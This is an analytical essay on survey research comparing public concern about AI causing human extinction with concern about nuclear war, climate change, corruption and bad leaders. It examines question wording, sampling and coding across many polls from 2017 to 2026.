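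For the second poll, YouGov dropped the question about intelligence and moved the one about profound risks to after the extinction questions. It first asked how likely humanity was to end at all, and added the eight other causes. It also let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did, and asked only the rest how concerned they were. This time 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, almost the same as before.

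This is reassuring, but YouGov made all the changes at once. Removing the alarming quotation may have lowered concern while a page of questions about the end of the world raised it by the same amount. To rule that out, YouGov would have had to change one thing at a time and assign people to the versions at random.

YouGov did randomly vary the wording of another question, which asked whether people would support a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development. Support was 57% when the question gave no arguments for or against, 61% when it mentioned technology leaders' fears, and 60% when it also mentioned their critics. YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect. But only about 330 people saw each version, so the margin of error on the difference between two versions is at least 7 points, and the test would have missed a modest effect.

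There is also a larger difference in these results, between two polls that used identical wording. The version that cited only the technology leaders got 69% support in the first poll and 61% in the second, a gap too large to be chance. Perhaps the earlier questions mattered after all, or perhaps support faded as the open letter calling for a pause dropped out of the news. Either would be a reason for caution about comparing single percentages from different polls on AI, even when the questions match word for word.

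As with nuclear weapons, more people were concerned about extinction by AI (46%) than about extinction in general (43%), but for AI the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In Chapman's 2026 survey, by contrast, heavy users of AI worried about it less. Age may explain some of the 2023 gap. ChatGPT was less than five months old, and its early users were probably young. Among adults under 30, 60% were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and older. Concern about nuclear weapons hardly varied with age or AI use.

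### What "concerned about the possibility" means

Rethink Priorities objected to YouGov's question, which asked how concerned people were "about the possibility" that AI would end the human race. As with Chapman's fear ratings, the answers could reflect how probable people think this is, how bad it would be, how anxious they feel, or a mixture. Someone who considers extinction by AI almost impossible could still answer "very concerned" because it would be so bad.

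This is a serious objection to the 46% figure but a weaker one to the ranking. All nine causes lead to the same outcome, so its severity should raise concern about each of them equally and cannot explain why nuclear weapons are 20 points ahead of AI. The gap may even look smaller than it is, if many people who think extinction by AI is very unlikely still call themselves concerned because the outcome would be so bad.

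Rethink Priorities asked Americans how much they worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI. It estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. The question covered every harm from AI, including lost jobs, so active worry about extinction must be rarer still. YouGov found a similar pattern in Britain the same year. When thinking about AI, 17% of Britons thought first of its apocalyptic potential, while 52% thought first of everyday matters such as jobs.

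Asking about likelihood separately also lowers the figures if the question sets a deadline. Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. YouGov's 44% came from a question with no deadline, so it included people who expected extinction in the distant future. To check whether respondents hid their real views for fear of looking foolish, Rethink Priorities asked them to guess how many other Americans thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, twice the estimated 9%. That could mean some people hid their own belief, but people are also bad at guessing what others think.

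### Readings from 2026

Four polls from 2026 give very different impressions of how many Americans see AI as a threat to humanity's existence.

| Poll | Danger | Answers counted | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov (2026), March 31 to April 2 | AI causing the end of the human race | "very" or "somewhat" concerned | 45 |
| The Argument, May 29 to June 3 | Humanity going extinct because of AI | "likely" | 27 |
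| Politico, September 13 to 15 | Advanced AI destroying humanity | "moderate" or "significant" risk, or "almost certain" | 63 |
| Quinnipiac University, released September 30 | Future AI threatening human survival | "very" or "somewhat" concerned | 73 |

The lowest figure comes from the online magazine The Argument. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. The sample left out unregistered adults, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points, and the answer options matter more.

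The research company Public First ran Politico's poll online among 2,064 adults. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% considered the destruction of humanity almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The newspaper rounded the total of 63% up to "about two-thirds". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. "Terrified" is a strong word for a majority that depends on the people who answered "moderate". Without them the figure is 37%. The Argument's 27% falls between that figure and the 17% who answered "almost certain", so the polls need not contradict each other.

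Suppose a woman thinks there is a 15% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. She could honestly tell The Argument that this is not likely, Politico that the risk is moderate and Quinnipiac that she is very concerned. Two of the three polls would count her as worried. There may be many people like her. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes an earlier survey in which Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, so roughly half of respondents gave a figure at least that high, although the most common answer was only about 1%.

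Survey respondents may call an outcome "somewhat likely" even if they don't expect it to happen. Android Central (2025) reported on a Yahoo/YouGov survey under a headline saying that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. In the same survey, 61% said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. People can hold both views if they use "somewhat likely" for anything they wouldn't rule out, but then the headline was wrong to say they think AI will destroy humanity.

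The figures from YouGov and Quinnipiac are harder to reconcile, because both polls asked how concerned people were and counted the top two of four levels of concern. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. In YouGov's poll, the shares were 18% and 27%. One difference is that 18% of YouGov's respondents answered "not sure", while all but 2% of Quinnipiac's chose a level of concern. Leaving them out would raise YouGov's total from 45% to 55%. If the unsure respondents would have divided like everyone else, that accounts for about 10 of the 28 points between the polls.

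The wording probably explains some of the rest. YouGov asked about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race". Quinnipiac asked about future AI systems that could potentially threaten human survival, which is a much weaker claim because something can threaten survival without ending it. Quinnipiac's wording also doesn't specify who controls the AI, and in the same poll more people were concerned about humans using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own.

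The news also changed between the polls. In early September a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading American companies to slow down. Politico's pollsters started work within days, and Quinnipiac published its results two weeks later. YouGov had finished its survey in April and The Argument in early June. Since the questions differed too, these four polls cannot show how much the events of September frightened people.

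Voters from both parties shared the alarm in September. *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), published by the conservative outlet Blaze Media, breaks down the results by vote in the 2024 presidential election. Among both Trump and Harris voters, 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. Harris voters were more likely to call the risk significant (26%, compared with 17% of Trump voters), and similar shares of the two groups called it moderate.

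The best evidence of a trend comes from YouGov, which asked Americans in almost the same form in 2023 and 2026 how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. In April 2023, 46% were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 45% in the spring of 2026. The share did not measurably change, even though AI went from a novelty to something most Americans had tried in those three years. Asking the question again now would show whether September made a lasting difference.

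## What people name when no list is given

YouGov's lists had no entry for bad leaders, but people can name them when asked an open question. The result then depends on how researchers sort the answers. "Putin starts a nuclear war", for example, could go under leaders or weapons.

### Fifty Nobel laureates

Times Higher Education's *Do great minds think alike?* (2017) reports the views of 50 Nobel laureates on the biggest threat to humankind. About 235 winners in science, medicine and economics were then alive. The magazine, which covers universities, ran the survey with the organisers of the annual laureate meeting in Lindau, Germany. Laureates are not a sample of the public, but few of these 50 were AI specialists.

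Newspapers printed the answers as a ranking. The Week's *Nobel Prize winners say Trump is among greatest threats to mankind* listed population growth and environmental damage first, with 34%, and nuclear war second, with 23%. "Donald Trump and ignorant leaders" and AI had 6% each.

The tie between AI and ignorant leaders seems to be a misprint. Only two laureates named AI, according to Times Higher Education, while three named ignorant leaders, according to the head counts on the website JOE (2017). WRAL TechWire, a technology news site, puts AI at 4% in its copy of the list.

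The misprint also helps to explain why the percentages in The Week add up to 105%. With AI at 4%, they add up to 103%, and the extra three points come from rounding, because all eleven shares round up. Some laureates named more than one threat, but this doesn't raise the total because the percentages are shares of answers, not of laureates. The head counts, plus one answer for Facebook, come to 53 answers. The 18 answers about population and the environment are 34% of those 53, but would be 36% of the 50 laureates.

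Three laureates out of 50 is 6%, but this is weak evidence about laureates in general. The usual margin-of-error formula is unreliable at such small numbers and gives a range that starts below zero, so the range here is based on which true shares could plausibly have produced three answers in 50. A random group of 50 would include three or more laureates with this view only about one time in 40 if just over 1% of all laureates held it, and three or fewer about as rarely if 17% did. The 95% interval is therefore about 1% to 17% for ignorant leaders, and the same method gives about 0.5% to 14% for AI. Both intervals treat the 50 as a random draw, but they were the laureates who chose to reply.

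The count for leaders also depends on how the magazine sorted the answers. Under nuclear war, it included an Israeli laureate who complained of "warmonger dictators" and a German one who singled out "populist regimes in possession of nuclear weapons". Both blamed rulers, and moving their answers would raise the count for leaders from three to five and cut the count for nuclear war from twelve to ten. Moving the whole nuclear group would be wrong, because a third laureate in it, the NASA physicist John Mather, was more worried about terrorists getting the weapons.

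The Lindau organisers combined the answers about leaders with those about nuclear war. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Annual Report 2017* (2017) names "ignorant political leaders with access to nuclear weapons" as one of the two gravest threats, alongside the environment. Together, leaders and nuclear war have 15 answers, not far behind the 18 for population and the environment. Bad leaders can therefore rank near the top or near the bottom of the survey, depending on whether they are counted with nuclear war.

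The question may have discouraged people from naming leaders, because it also asked whether science could do anything to mitigate the threat, according to the wording reproduced by Population Matters, a charity concerned with population growth. That favours answers such as disease or climate change, where science has an obvious role. One of the two laureates who named Trump added, "I don't think science can do much about him."

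The laureates expressed much more concern when asked about politics directly. In Times Higher Education's *Populism and polarisation ‘threaten science’, Nobel laureates say* (2017), 70% of them called populism and political polarisation a grave or serious threat to scientific progress. A threat to science is much milder than a threat to humankind, so the 70% and the 6% measure different concerns. But the laureates were more troubled by politics than the ranking of threats suggests.

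### What Britons wrote

*British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) reports a much larger survey, which Rethink Priorities ran in the summer of 2024. It asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list the three things they thought most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. The respondents were Prolific volunteers, who were paid 30 pence for about two minutes' work. They learned the subject only after opening the survey, so it should not have attracted people with a special interest in extinction. The researchers weighted the answers by age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote in that year's general election.

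An estimated 58% of Britons would name climate change, 42% nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% pandemics. Cosmic events such as asteroid strikes came next at 25%, compared with 10% for natural disasters and 9% for AI. Answers that blamed a politician, a party or an ideology had their own category, "Political", which ranked below cosmic events.

Climate change was the most common answer only when the researchers counted weapons of mass destruction separately from other kinds of war. When they combined the two, 75% of people named at least one, more than the 65% who named climate change or another environmental problem. So a third of Britons named war but not weapons of mass destruction.

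### How a rule assigns the blame

Elsey and Moss sorted more than 4,000 short answers into 18 categories of risk, plus one for other answers and one for nonsense. They drew up the risk categories from a pilot study, earlier research and the answers themselves. GPT-4o-mini, a small AI language model from OpenAI, assigned each distinct answer to a category and rated how well it fitted. The researchers then showed the model each answer with its category and the category's definition, and asked whether the choice was right. Finally, a human coder went through the results, which were sorted by category and fit, and confirmed or changed them.

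The researchers thought the model sorted the answers very well, but they had not formally measured its accuracy, so they checked its work by hand. This check is reassuring, although a person who sees a suggested category may accept it too readily. A stricter test would have a second person sort some of the answers without seeing the model's choices and report how often the two agreed.

The definitions matter more than who or what applies them. These invented answers show which categories different ways of blaming a leader or a machine would probably fall into under the rules.

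| Invented answer | Likely category |
|---|---|
| "Putin" | Political |
| "Putin starts a nuclear war" | Nuclear weapons or WMDs |
| "Putin starts a third world war" | War and mass violence |
| "Politicians ignoring global warming" | Climate change |
| "Killer robots" | Technology: AI |
| "Technology out of control" | Technology: General |

The nuclear category covers references to nuclear war, while "Political" covers more general political concerns. A coder who must choose one category for "Putin starts a nuclear war" will therefore almost certainly choose nuclear weapons. This is sensible in a study of what might kill everyone, but it loses the information needed to study whom people fear, because leaders are counted only when the respondent doesn't say how they would do the damage.

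Many people could be missed this way. If one in eight of the Britons who named war or weapons of mass destruction was thinking mainly of the rulers who would use them, that group would be as large as the one that named AI. Nobody knows the true proportion. Researchers could identify some of these people by sorting every answer twice, once by event and once by culprit, so that an answer about Putin starting a nuclear war counted under both headings. But many people probably wrote only "nuclear war", and researchers would have had to ask them who they thought would start it.

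The AI category also overcounts and undercounts fear of runaway AI. It includes any mention of AI or robots, so it counts "terrorists using AI", which is misuse, but misses "technology out of control", even from someone who meant runaway AI. Both errors are probably small compared with the problem with leaders, because people who fear runaway AI have few ways to describe it without mentioning AI, robots or computers.

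When Gallup asked Americans an open question about the country's most important problem in September 2026, 30% gave answers that its *Most Important Problem* files under "The government/Poor leadership". This category catches many complaints about leaders but mixes them with complaints about the system, so an incompetent president and a deadlocked Congress are counted together. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) similarly says that it isn't clear exactly what Americans who give this answer think is wrong. The British "Political" category, by contrast, probably misses most of the people who fear what leaders might do with weapons.

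### Why fewer people name AI than choose it

In Britain, 9% of respondents named AI in 2024 when given no list, about half the 17% who chose it from YouGov's list in 2023.

| Cause | Chosen from YouGov's list, 2023 (%) | Named without a list, 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war (list); weapons of mass destruction (no list) | 55 | 42 |
| Climate change | 38 | 58 |
| A pandemic | 29 | 37 |
| An asteroid (list); any cosmic event (no list) | 20 | 25 |
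| AI | 17 | 9 |

Both surveys allowed three answers, but YouGov's respondents chose only about two on average, while nine in ten of Elsey and Moss's gave three. More answers per person should mean higher percentages, and Elsey and Moss did find higher percentages for climate change, pandemics and cosmic events. Their figure for nuclear weapons was lower, but many people had written "war" instead. Their figure for AI was also no higher than YouGov's, and no similar difference in wording explains it.

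Elsey and Moss guess that people may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until someone mentions it, but then find it plausible. Their other guess is that people think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, and that seeing it on a pollster's list would reassure them that it was an acceptable answer.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of threats to humanity's survival, has found some evidence that AI doesn't come to mind for most people. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes ten surveys in which the group asked a total of 500 American and Dutch adults to rank events that could cause human extinction within a century. About 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch named AI. The difference between the two countries could easily be chance, because there were probably only about 150 Dutch respondents, given that three of the ten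 surveys used Dutch news items.

The participants then read an article or watched a video about the dangers of AI and answered again. On average, 40% named AI for the first time or ranked it higher than before, though the figure ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the article or video. This is weak evidence that people find the danger plausible once they hear about it, because participants could easily guess what the researchers hoped to see, and there was no comparison group that read about something else.

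Their answers before seeing the news items are more useful. When asked directly, they put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century at 13.5% on average, although about nine in ten of them had not named AI themselves. At least some of the people who left AI out must have thought it a real possibility, even though a few very high guesses can pull up an average.

It is harder to judge whether embarrassment kept people from naming AI. They typed their answers into a website, which is less awkward than telling an interviewer that AI may kill everyone. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of respondents that no answer is too strange, without mentioning AI. If that half named AI more often, embarrassment would be part of the explanation.

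A brief scare in 2023 could also have raised YouGov's figure, but the Observatory's later surveys found no sign that Americans named AI less often in 2024 than in 2023.

The limit of three answers affects who names AI as well as how many do. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, tended to name AI more than other voters did, even though the party's manifesto did not mention it. Elsey and Moss were not sure why, but they suggested, as Rethink Priorities did about Republicans, that fewer of these voters named climate change, so more of them had an answer left for AI.

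### American answers since 2022

The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, and the share who name AI has risen every time. The latest result comes from its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, published later in 2026 ("xrisk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival).

| Survey | Americans who named AI (%) |
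|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7 |
| April 2023 | 12 |
| April 2024 | 15 |
| December 2025 | 24 |
| 2026 | 34 |

Each survey had 300 to 350 participants. If they were random samples, the rise from 24% to 34% would have a margin of error of about 7 points, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. The same would be true of every other change except the one from 12% to 15%. The Observatory's researcher suspects that the latest rise came from faster progress in AI and from heavy news coverage of rogue AI over the summer.

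The 34% is a poor estimate for the whole country. The participants were volunteers from Prolific. In a comment on the first study, Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, with 74% having voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The liberal tilt may not matter much, since Democrats were no more likely than Republicans to choose AI from YouGov's list. A bigger worry is that people who do online studies for money probably come across AI more than most people do. The Observatory calls its method rough and says that some participants do not take the questions seriously.

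The trend is more believable than the level, because the question, the coding rule and the source of participants stayed the same. "Robots" and "computers" counted as AI throughout, but "technology" did not. The rise could still be exaggerated, because Prolific's users may have become familiar with AI faster than other Americans did over the four years. Some may also have let a chatbot write their answers, and a chatbot asked for three likely causes of extinction may well include AI.

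Americans' concern about AI ending the human race hardly changed between YouGov's polls of April 2023 and spring 2026. Over much of that period, the share of people naming AI in the Observatory's surveys doubled. These findings can both be right, because YouGov mentioned the danger and asked people how they felt about it, while the Observatory recorded whether they thought of it themselves. AI may now come to mind more easily even though no more people are worried about it.

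The American results also complicate the British finding that fewer people name AI than choose it from a list. In August 2025, 16% of Americans chose AI from YouGov's list, and four months later 24% named it in the Observatory's survey. Much of the difference could come from the number of answers people gave. YouGov's respondents chose about 2.3 causes each, and if they had all chosen three, in the same proportions, AI's share would have been about 21%. Prolific's users may account for the rest. But AI may also now come to mind so easily that a list makes little difference.

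The Existential Risk Observatory classes people as "aware" of the risk if they name AI and unaware if they don't. Readers of its December 2025 results objected that someone can know about the danger and consider three others more likely. It replied that this was unlikely to matter much, because few people have three other serious worries about extinction. But nearly everyone in the British survey filled all three spaces, mostly with war, the environment and disease, which suggests otherwise. The answers are better evidence of whether people rank AI among the most likely causes than of whether they have heard of the danger.

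The Observatory has published no matching figure for bad leaders, because it sorted the answers only by whether they mentioned AI. It offers its data on request, so another researcher could count how many answers from the five surveys blamed bad leaders.

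## AI beside government failure and other world problems

Polls about extinction leave out most of the harm people expect from bad government, because that harm would not kill everyone. Other polls have asked about AI as one of many world problems, and a few of them also list corruption or failing institutions.

### An American survey from 2018

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey of 2,000 American adults that YouGov ran in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT came out. They took 15 global risks from a World Economic Forum report and showed each respondent five, picked at random. Respondents judged how likely each risk was to happen within ten years, choosing among seven bands from "less than 5%" to "more than 95%", and then rated how bad it would be, from 0 (minimal) to 4 (catastrophic).

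The questionnaire, reproduced in *Appendix B*, lists a form of government failure, "failure of regional or global governance", which it explains as bodies such as the European Union or the United Nations being unable to resolve important issues. The table compares it with AI and two related risks. The averages leave out people who answered "I don't know" and use the midpoint of each band.

| Risk | People asked | Average likelihood (%) | Average impact (0 to 4) | Called it catastrophic (%) |
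|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict between major countries | 625 | 60 | 2.7 | 15 |
| Failure to address climate change | 666 | 56 | 2.2 | 14 |
| Failure of regional or global governance | 652 | 55 | 2.4 | 11 |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 573 | 44 | 2.2 | 15 |

Governance failure ranked ninth of the 15 risks for likelihood, and AI tied with synthetic biology for last. The 11-point gap between governance failure and AI is far larger than its margin of error, which is about 3.5 points before allowing for weighting. The gap in impact is less certain, at 0.2 with a margin of about 0.14. Opinion was also more divided on AI's impact. More people called it catastrophic than said so of governance failure, but more also called it minimal or minor (22%, compared with 12%).

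The governance item is a poor measure of fear of bad leaders. It covers only the failure of international institutions, so respondents who feared a reckless president could not report that fear, except perhaps under the item on conflict between major countries. Its condition is also easier to meet than the AI item's, because the United Nations fails to resolve important issues in most years, whereas the AI item requires widespread harm.

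The AI item, by contrast, covers too much. Respondents saw it defined as "intended or unintended consequences" of AI that cause widespread harm to humans, the economy and the environment. This includes deliberate misuse, such as a dictator's use of armed drones, and unintended harms such as runaway AI, mass unemployment and ordinary software faults. Since runaway AI is only one part of the item, consistent respondents would have rated it no more likely than the whole, and the gap with governance would have been at least as wide.

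To separate some of these meanings, we can use another part of the same survey, in which Zhang and Dafoe asked about 13 problems that AI might cause, again showing each person five. Respondents thought surveillance, fake content online, cyber attacks and threats to data privacy were the most likely to affect many people within ten years. Most of these are misuse. They rated "value alignment", meaning AI systems that unintentionally act against their users' values, about 7% less likely, and accidents with critical AI systems that kill at least a tenth of humanity about 5% lower than that. Much of the 44% was therefore probably about misuse.

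The ten-year limit may also have lowered AI's score. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that Americans either saw no great danger in AI or expected the danger later. The second explanation is supported by the 12% who thought that machines able to outdo the typical person at almost all economically relevant tasks would be extremely bad, possibly to the point of human extinction. But the median respondent gave such machines a 54% chance of arriving by 2028, so anyone who expected the danger later must have expected a delay between the machines' arrival and the harm.

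### Corruption and AI on the same list

A better comparison comes from GlobeScan, a research and advisory firm. In 2023 it asked 29,565 people in 31 countries and territories how serious they considered each of a list of possible global problems. GlobeScan's *Putting AI Concerns in Perspective* reports that 26% called the dangers of AI very serious and 64% said the same of climate change, but it doesn't mention corruption.

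GlobeScan's *Societal Shift* (2025) reports a survey from July and August 2025 in which about 32,000 people in 33 countries and territories rated the seriousness of 29 problems. Corruption came third, with 61% calling it very serious, behind war (68%) and cancer (66%). The dangers of AI came second to last, at 27%, ahead of only overconsumption (23%). "Social/political division", a milder complaint about politics, still ranked above AI, at 38%.

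The same people rated both problems on the same scale, and with a sample this large, chance cannot explain a 34-point gap. The breadth of the AI item cannot explain it either, because "the dangers of artificial intelligence" covers lost jobs and faked videos as well as runaway AI, so the share who had runaway AI in mind must be smaller than 27%. "Corruption" also covers crooked companies and police who want bribes, though, as in Chapman's survey, it leaves out incompetence. Still, narrower wording seems unlikely to close a gap this large. More people appear to be troubled by the abuse of power than by runaway AI, and the evidence for this is much stronger here than in Chapman's American surveys.

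GlobeScan's ranking, though, measures how serious people think a problem is, which is not quite the same as how much they fear it. Like Gallup's question about problems today, GlobeScan's wording favours harms that already exist, so a person who expects AI to escape human control in 2040 could truthfully call it "not very serious" now. The ranking also counts only the top answer, and adding the "somewhat serious" answers might narrow the gap.

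The averages weight every country equally, so Singapore counts as much as India. The samples represent people who are online, so they exclude much of the population in Kenya and Nigeria.

Worry about AI rose only from 26% to 27% between the two waves, while worry about climate change fell from 64% to 57%. GlobeScan added Morocco and Poland to the survey in the second wave. YouGov's American figures on extinction by AI changed as little as GlobeScan's AI figure, over a slightly longer period.

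Young people, like adults in general, are more concerned about corruption than about AI, even though they will live with AI longest. GlobeScan's *Gen Z Uprising* (2025) shows that Gen Z, the youngest adults, were the most likely to call corruption very serious (64%, compared with 58% of baby boomers and older people). GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) lists the equivalent Gen Z figures for AI by country, and these average about 26%. The gap is therefore about 38 points among Gen Z, slightly wider than among adults in general.

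GlobeScan also asked which problems were most important to address. According to GlobeScan's *Climate Change, Conflict, and Poverty Emerge...* (2026), only war, climate change and extreme poverty scored high on both seriousness and importance. Many people rated governance issues as serious, but fewer put them among the most urgent. People may have got used to corruption, or may doubt that anyone will fix it.

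### Where AI ranks higher

AI was a much more common concern in a 2026 poll by Public First, which also ran Politico's survey on the destruction of humanity. GZERO Media (2026) reports that Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and that just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. More people chose AI than immigration, energy security or rivalry between major powers.

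Public First's figure of a third is not far above GlobeScan's 27%, yet AI was near the bottom of GlobeScan's list and well up Public First's, mainly because the lists differed. GlobeScan's respondents could call all 29 problems very serious, and those problems included cancer, hunger and dirty water. Public First asked about the next five years, which favours a technology that is changing quickly. It also called the item "AI development", which someone could choose because it will matter a great deal, without thinking it dangerous. Chen (2026), in *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*, reports that more than 90% of Public First's respondents believed AI would transform the world.

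Loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common fears, along with misuse and job losses. Many respondents described AI "taking control". So people in many countries have runaway AI in mind when they say AI worries them. GlobeScan's broad item cannot show this. But GZERO Media gives no percentages for each fear, and the concerns it names do not include corruption or bad leaders.

The poll found that people in richer countries were clearly more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than people in poorer countries. Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic, followed by people in France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigerians were the most optimistic, ahead of people in Vietnam, India and Brazil.

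### Polls that leave AI out

The best-known regular poll on the subject cannot be used to compare the two fears, because AI was not among the 18 topics in its May edition. Every month the polling company Ipsos asks people in 30 countries to choose the three topics that worry them most in their own country. In the May edition of *What Worries the World?* (2026), 27% chose financial or political corruption, which ranked fifth behind inflation (32%), crime (31%), and unemployment and poverty (29% each).

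AI therefore has no rank in this poll, which does not mean that few people worry about it. Someone very worried about AI has to choose another option, perhaps unemployment if the worry is about work. The poll did not measure fear of war either until April 2022, when Ipsos added "military conflict between nations" after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In April 2026, during the war in Iran, 19% chose it. Covid-19, another late addition, has spent 18 months in first place since January 2020.

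Leaving a topic off the list hides any concern about it but barely changes the shares of the others. The shares for the 18 topics in May add up to 292%, so nearly everyone used all three choices. If Ipsos added AI and 15% of respondents chose it, the other topics would lose about 15 points between them. If each lost points in proportion to its share, corruption would drop by only 1.4 points and stay fifth, while AI would enter at about ninth. Corruption's high rank is therefore real, but it isn't evidence that people worry less about AI than about corruption.

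Other international polls leave out both. The Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, reports on a 2025 Pew survey in which people in 25 countries rated threats to their country. The five threats it names are false information online, the economy, terrorism, climate change and infectious disease. False information came first, with a median of 72% calling it a major threat. Some of those people may have been thinking of lying politicians or AI fakes.

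Ipsos' *World Affairs & Security Report 2026* (2026) covers AI, along with disinformation, cyberattacks and war between major powers. Ipsos found people unsure whether their governments were prepared for these risks. This is a doubt about competence, and it treats government as a protection that might fail rather than as a danger in its own right.

The Chapman and Ipsos surveys show opposite trends in American concern about corruption. In Chapman's survey, fear of corrupt officials fell by 8 points between 2025 and spring 2026. In the Ipsos poll, the share of Americans choosing corruption rose by 10 points to 37% over the year to May 2026, then reached 38% in June, the highest in ten years. Timing may explain part of the difference, because 6 of the 10 points came between April and May. The questions also differ, so fewer people may fear corrupt officials while more of those who do put corruption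 ahead of healthcare or crime.

### How the order varies by country

GlobeScan has the data to show whether corruption or AI causes more concern in each country, but it has published corruption percentages only as averages across countries. GlobeScan's *Public Concern About Corruption Varies Sharply Across the Global Landscape* (2026) reports that large majorities call corruption very serious in South Africa, Colombia, Peru, Brazil, Kenya, Indonesia and Nigeria. At most 39% of Gen Z in any of these countries say the same about AI, so corruption almost certainly ranks higher there. Concern about corruption is much lower in China, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Sweden and Germany, so the order there is less certain.

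The next table shows Ipsos' figures on corruption and GlobeScan's on AI. The columns come from different questions and age groups, so the useful comparisons are within each column.

| Country | Chose corruption as a top-three worry, May 2026 (%) | Gen Z calling the dangers of AI very serious, 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 65 | 39 |
| Peru | 52 | 28 |
| South Africa | 51 | 39 |
| Thailand | 50 | 12 |
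| United States | 37 | 40 |
| India | 30 | 40 |
| Britain | 12 | 30 |
| Japan | 11 | 12 |
| Australia | 11 | 34 |
| Singapore | 7 | 30 |

Worry about corruption varies far more across countries than worry about AI. If AI is the top worry anywhere, it is most likely in Singapore, where few people worry about corruption and young people are more concerned about AI than average. Thailand is the reverse. The Gen Z figures are rough because each rests on a fraction of a national sample, which was only 500 people in Singapore and about 1,000 in most other countries.

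Pollsters have suggested several reasons for these differences, but the surveys described here did not test them. The published figures allow only rough checks.

GlobeScan attributes the differences to experience, saying that people take corruption seriously where it keeps them from jobs, services or safety, but not where institutions work. An older Transparency International survey, summarised by Pew Research Center, partly supports this. Only 1% of people in Japan and Australia said they had paid a bribe in the past year, and both countries are low in the Ipsos column. But the figure for the United States was only 7%, and Americans now choose corruption about as often as Brazilians do. Most of them clearly don't mean bribery, which is consistent with Chapman's findings about money and influence.

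Exposure to AI is a less convincing explanation, at least in its simplest form. If hearing about AI made people afraid of it, the countries where people have heard the most should be the most worried. Tangermann's *International Polling Shows Fear of AI Across the World* cites a 2025 Pew survey in which about half of adults in Japan, Germany and France had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Yet GlobeScan found that young Indians and Kenyans were more likely than young Japanese, Germans or French people to call AI's dangers very serious. The comparison is imperfect, because GlobeScan surveyed only people who are online, and those people in India and Kenya have probably heard more about AI than the rest of the population.

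Using AI may affect people's attitudes toward it more than hearing about it does. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) compares countries by how much people use AI at work and how much they trust it. India and Nigeria are high on both measures, and Germany is low on both. As with the heavy users of AI in Chapman's survey, it isn't clear whether using AI changes people's attitudes or the attitudes come first. Fast economic growth may also produce both high use and high trust.

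India is hard to explain on any of these accounts. Its people were among the most optimistic in Public First's poll, but its Gen Z tied with America's for the most worried in GlobeScan's. Both results can be right, because a person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still think its dangers very serious. Indians may also be more willing than Germans or Japanese to choose the strongest answer on any scale, which would raise the scores for corruption and AI together without changing their order.

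Language is the hardest explanation to check. YouGov's *English speaking western countries more negative about AI than western Europeans* compares Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States with Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. GlobeScan's Gen Z figures show the same split. In the four English-speaking countries, 27% to 40% called the dangers of AI very serious, compared with 13% to 24% in the four of those European countries it surveyed. English speakers share films, news and social media, which could spread the same fears. The words "dangers" and "very serious" may also sound different in Italian. Pollsters could separate the effect of wording from that of shared media by randomly assigning bilingual people to answer in one language or the other. If those answering in English worried more, the wording would be at least partly responsible.

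## People using AI to do harm, or AI acting on its own

Public First's international poll found that people feared both the misuse of AI and the loss of human control over it. In two American polls from September 2026, more people were worried about humans using AI to do harm than about AI doing harm by itself. But "humans" can mean fraudsters and terrorists as well as presidents, so this is weaker evidence of concern about bad leaders than it looks.

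### Two polls with the same result

When asked to choose in the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% of people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, and 12% gave no opinion. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as running programs or using websites.

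Humans therefore led AI agents by 19 points. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* reports a sample of 1,202 adults, surveyed from September 24 to 27, and a margin of error of 3.5 points. That implies a margin of about 6.3 points on the gap, so the lead is well outside sampling error. Even if everyone without an opinion had chosen AI agents, humans would still have led by 52% to 45%.

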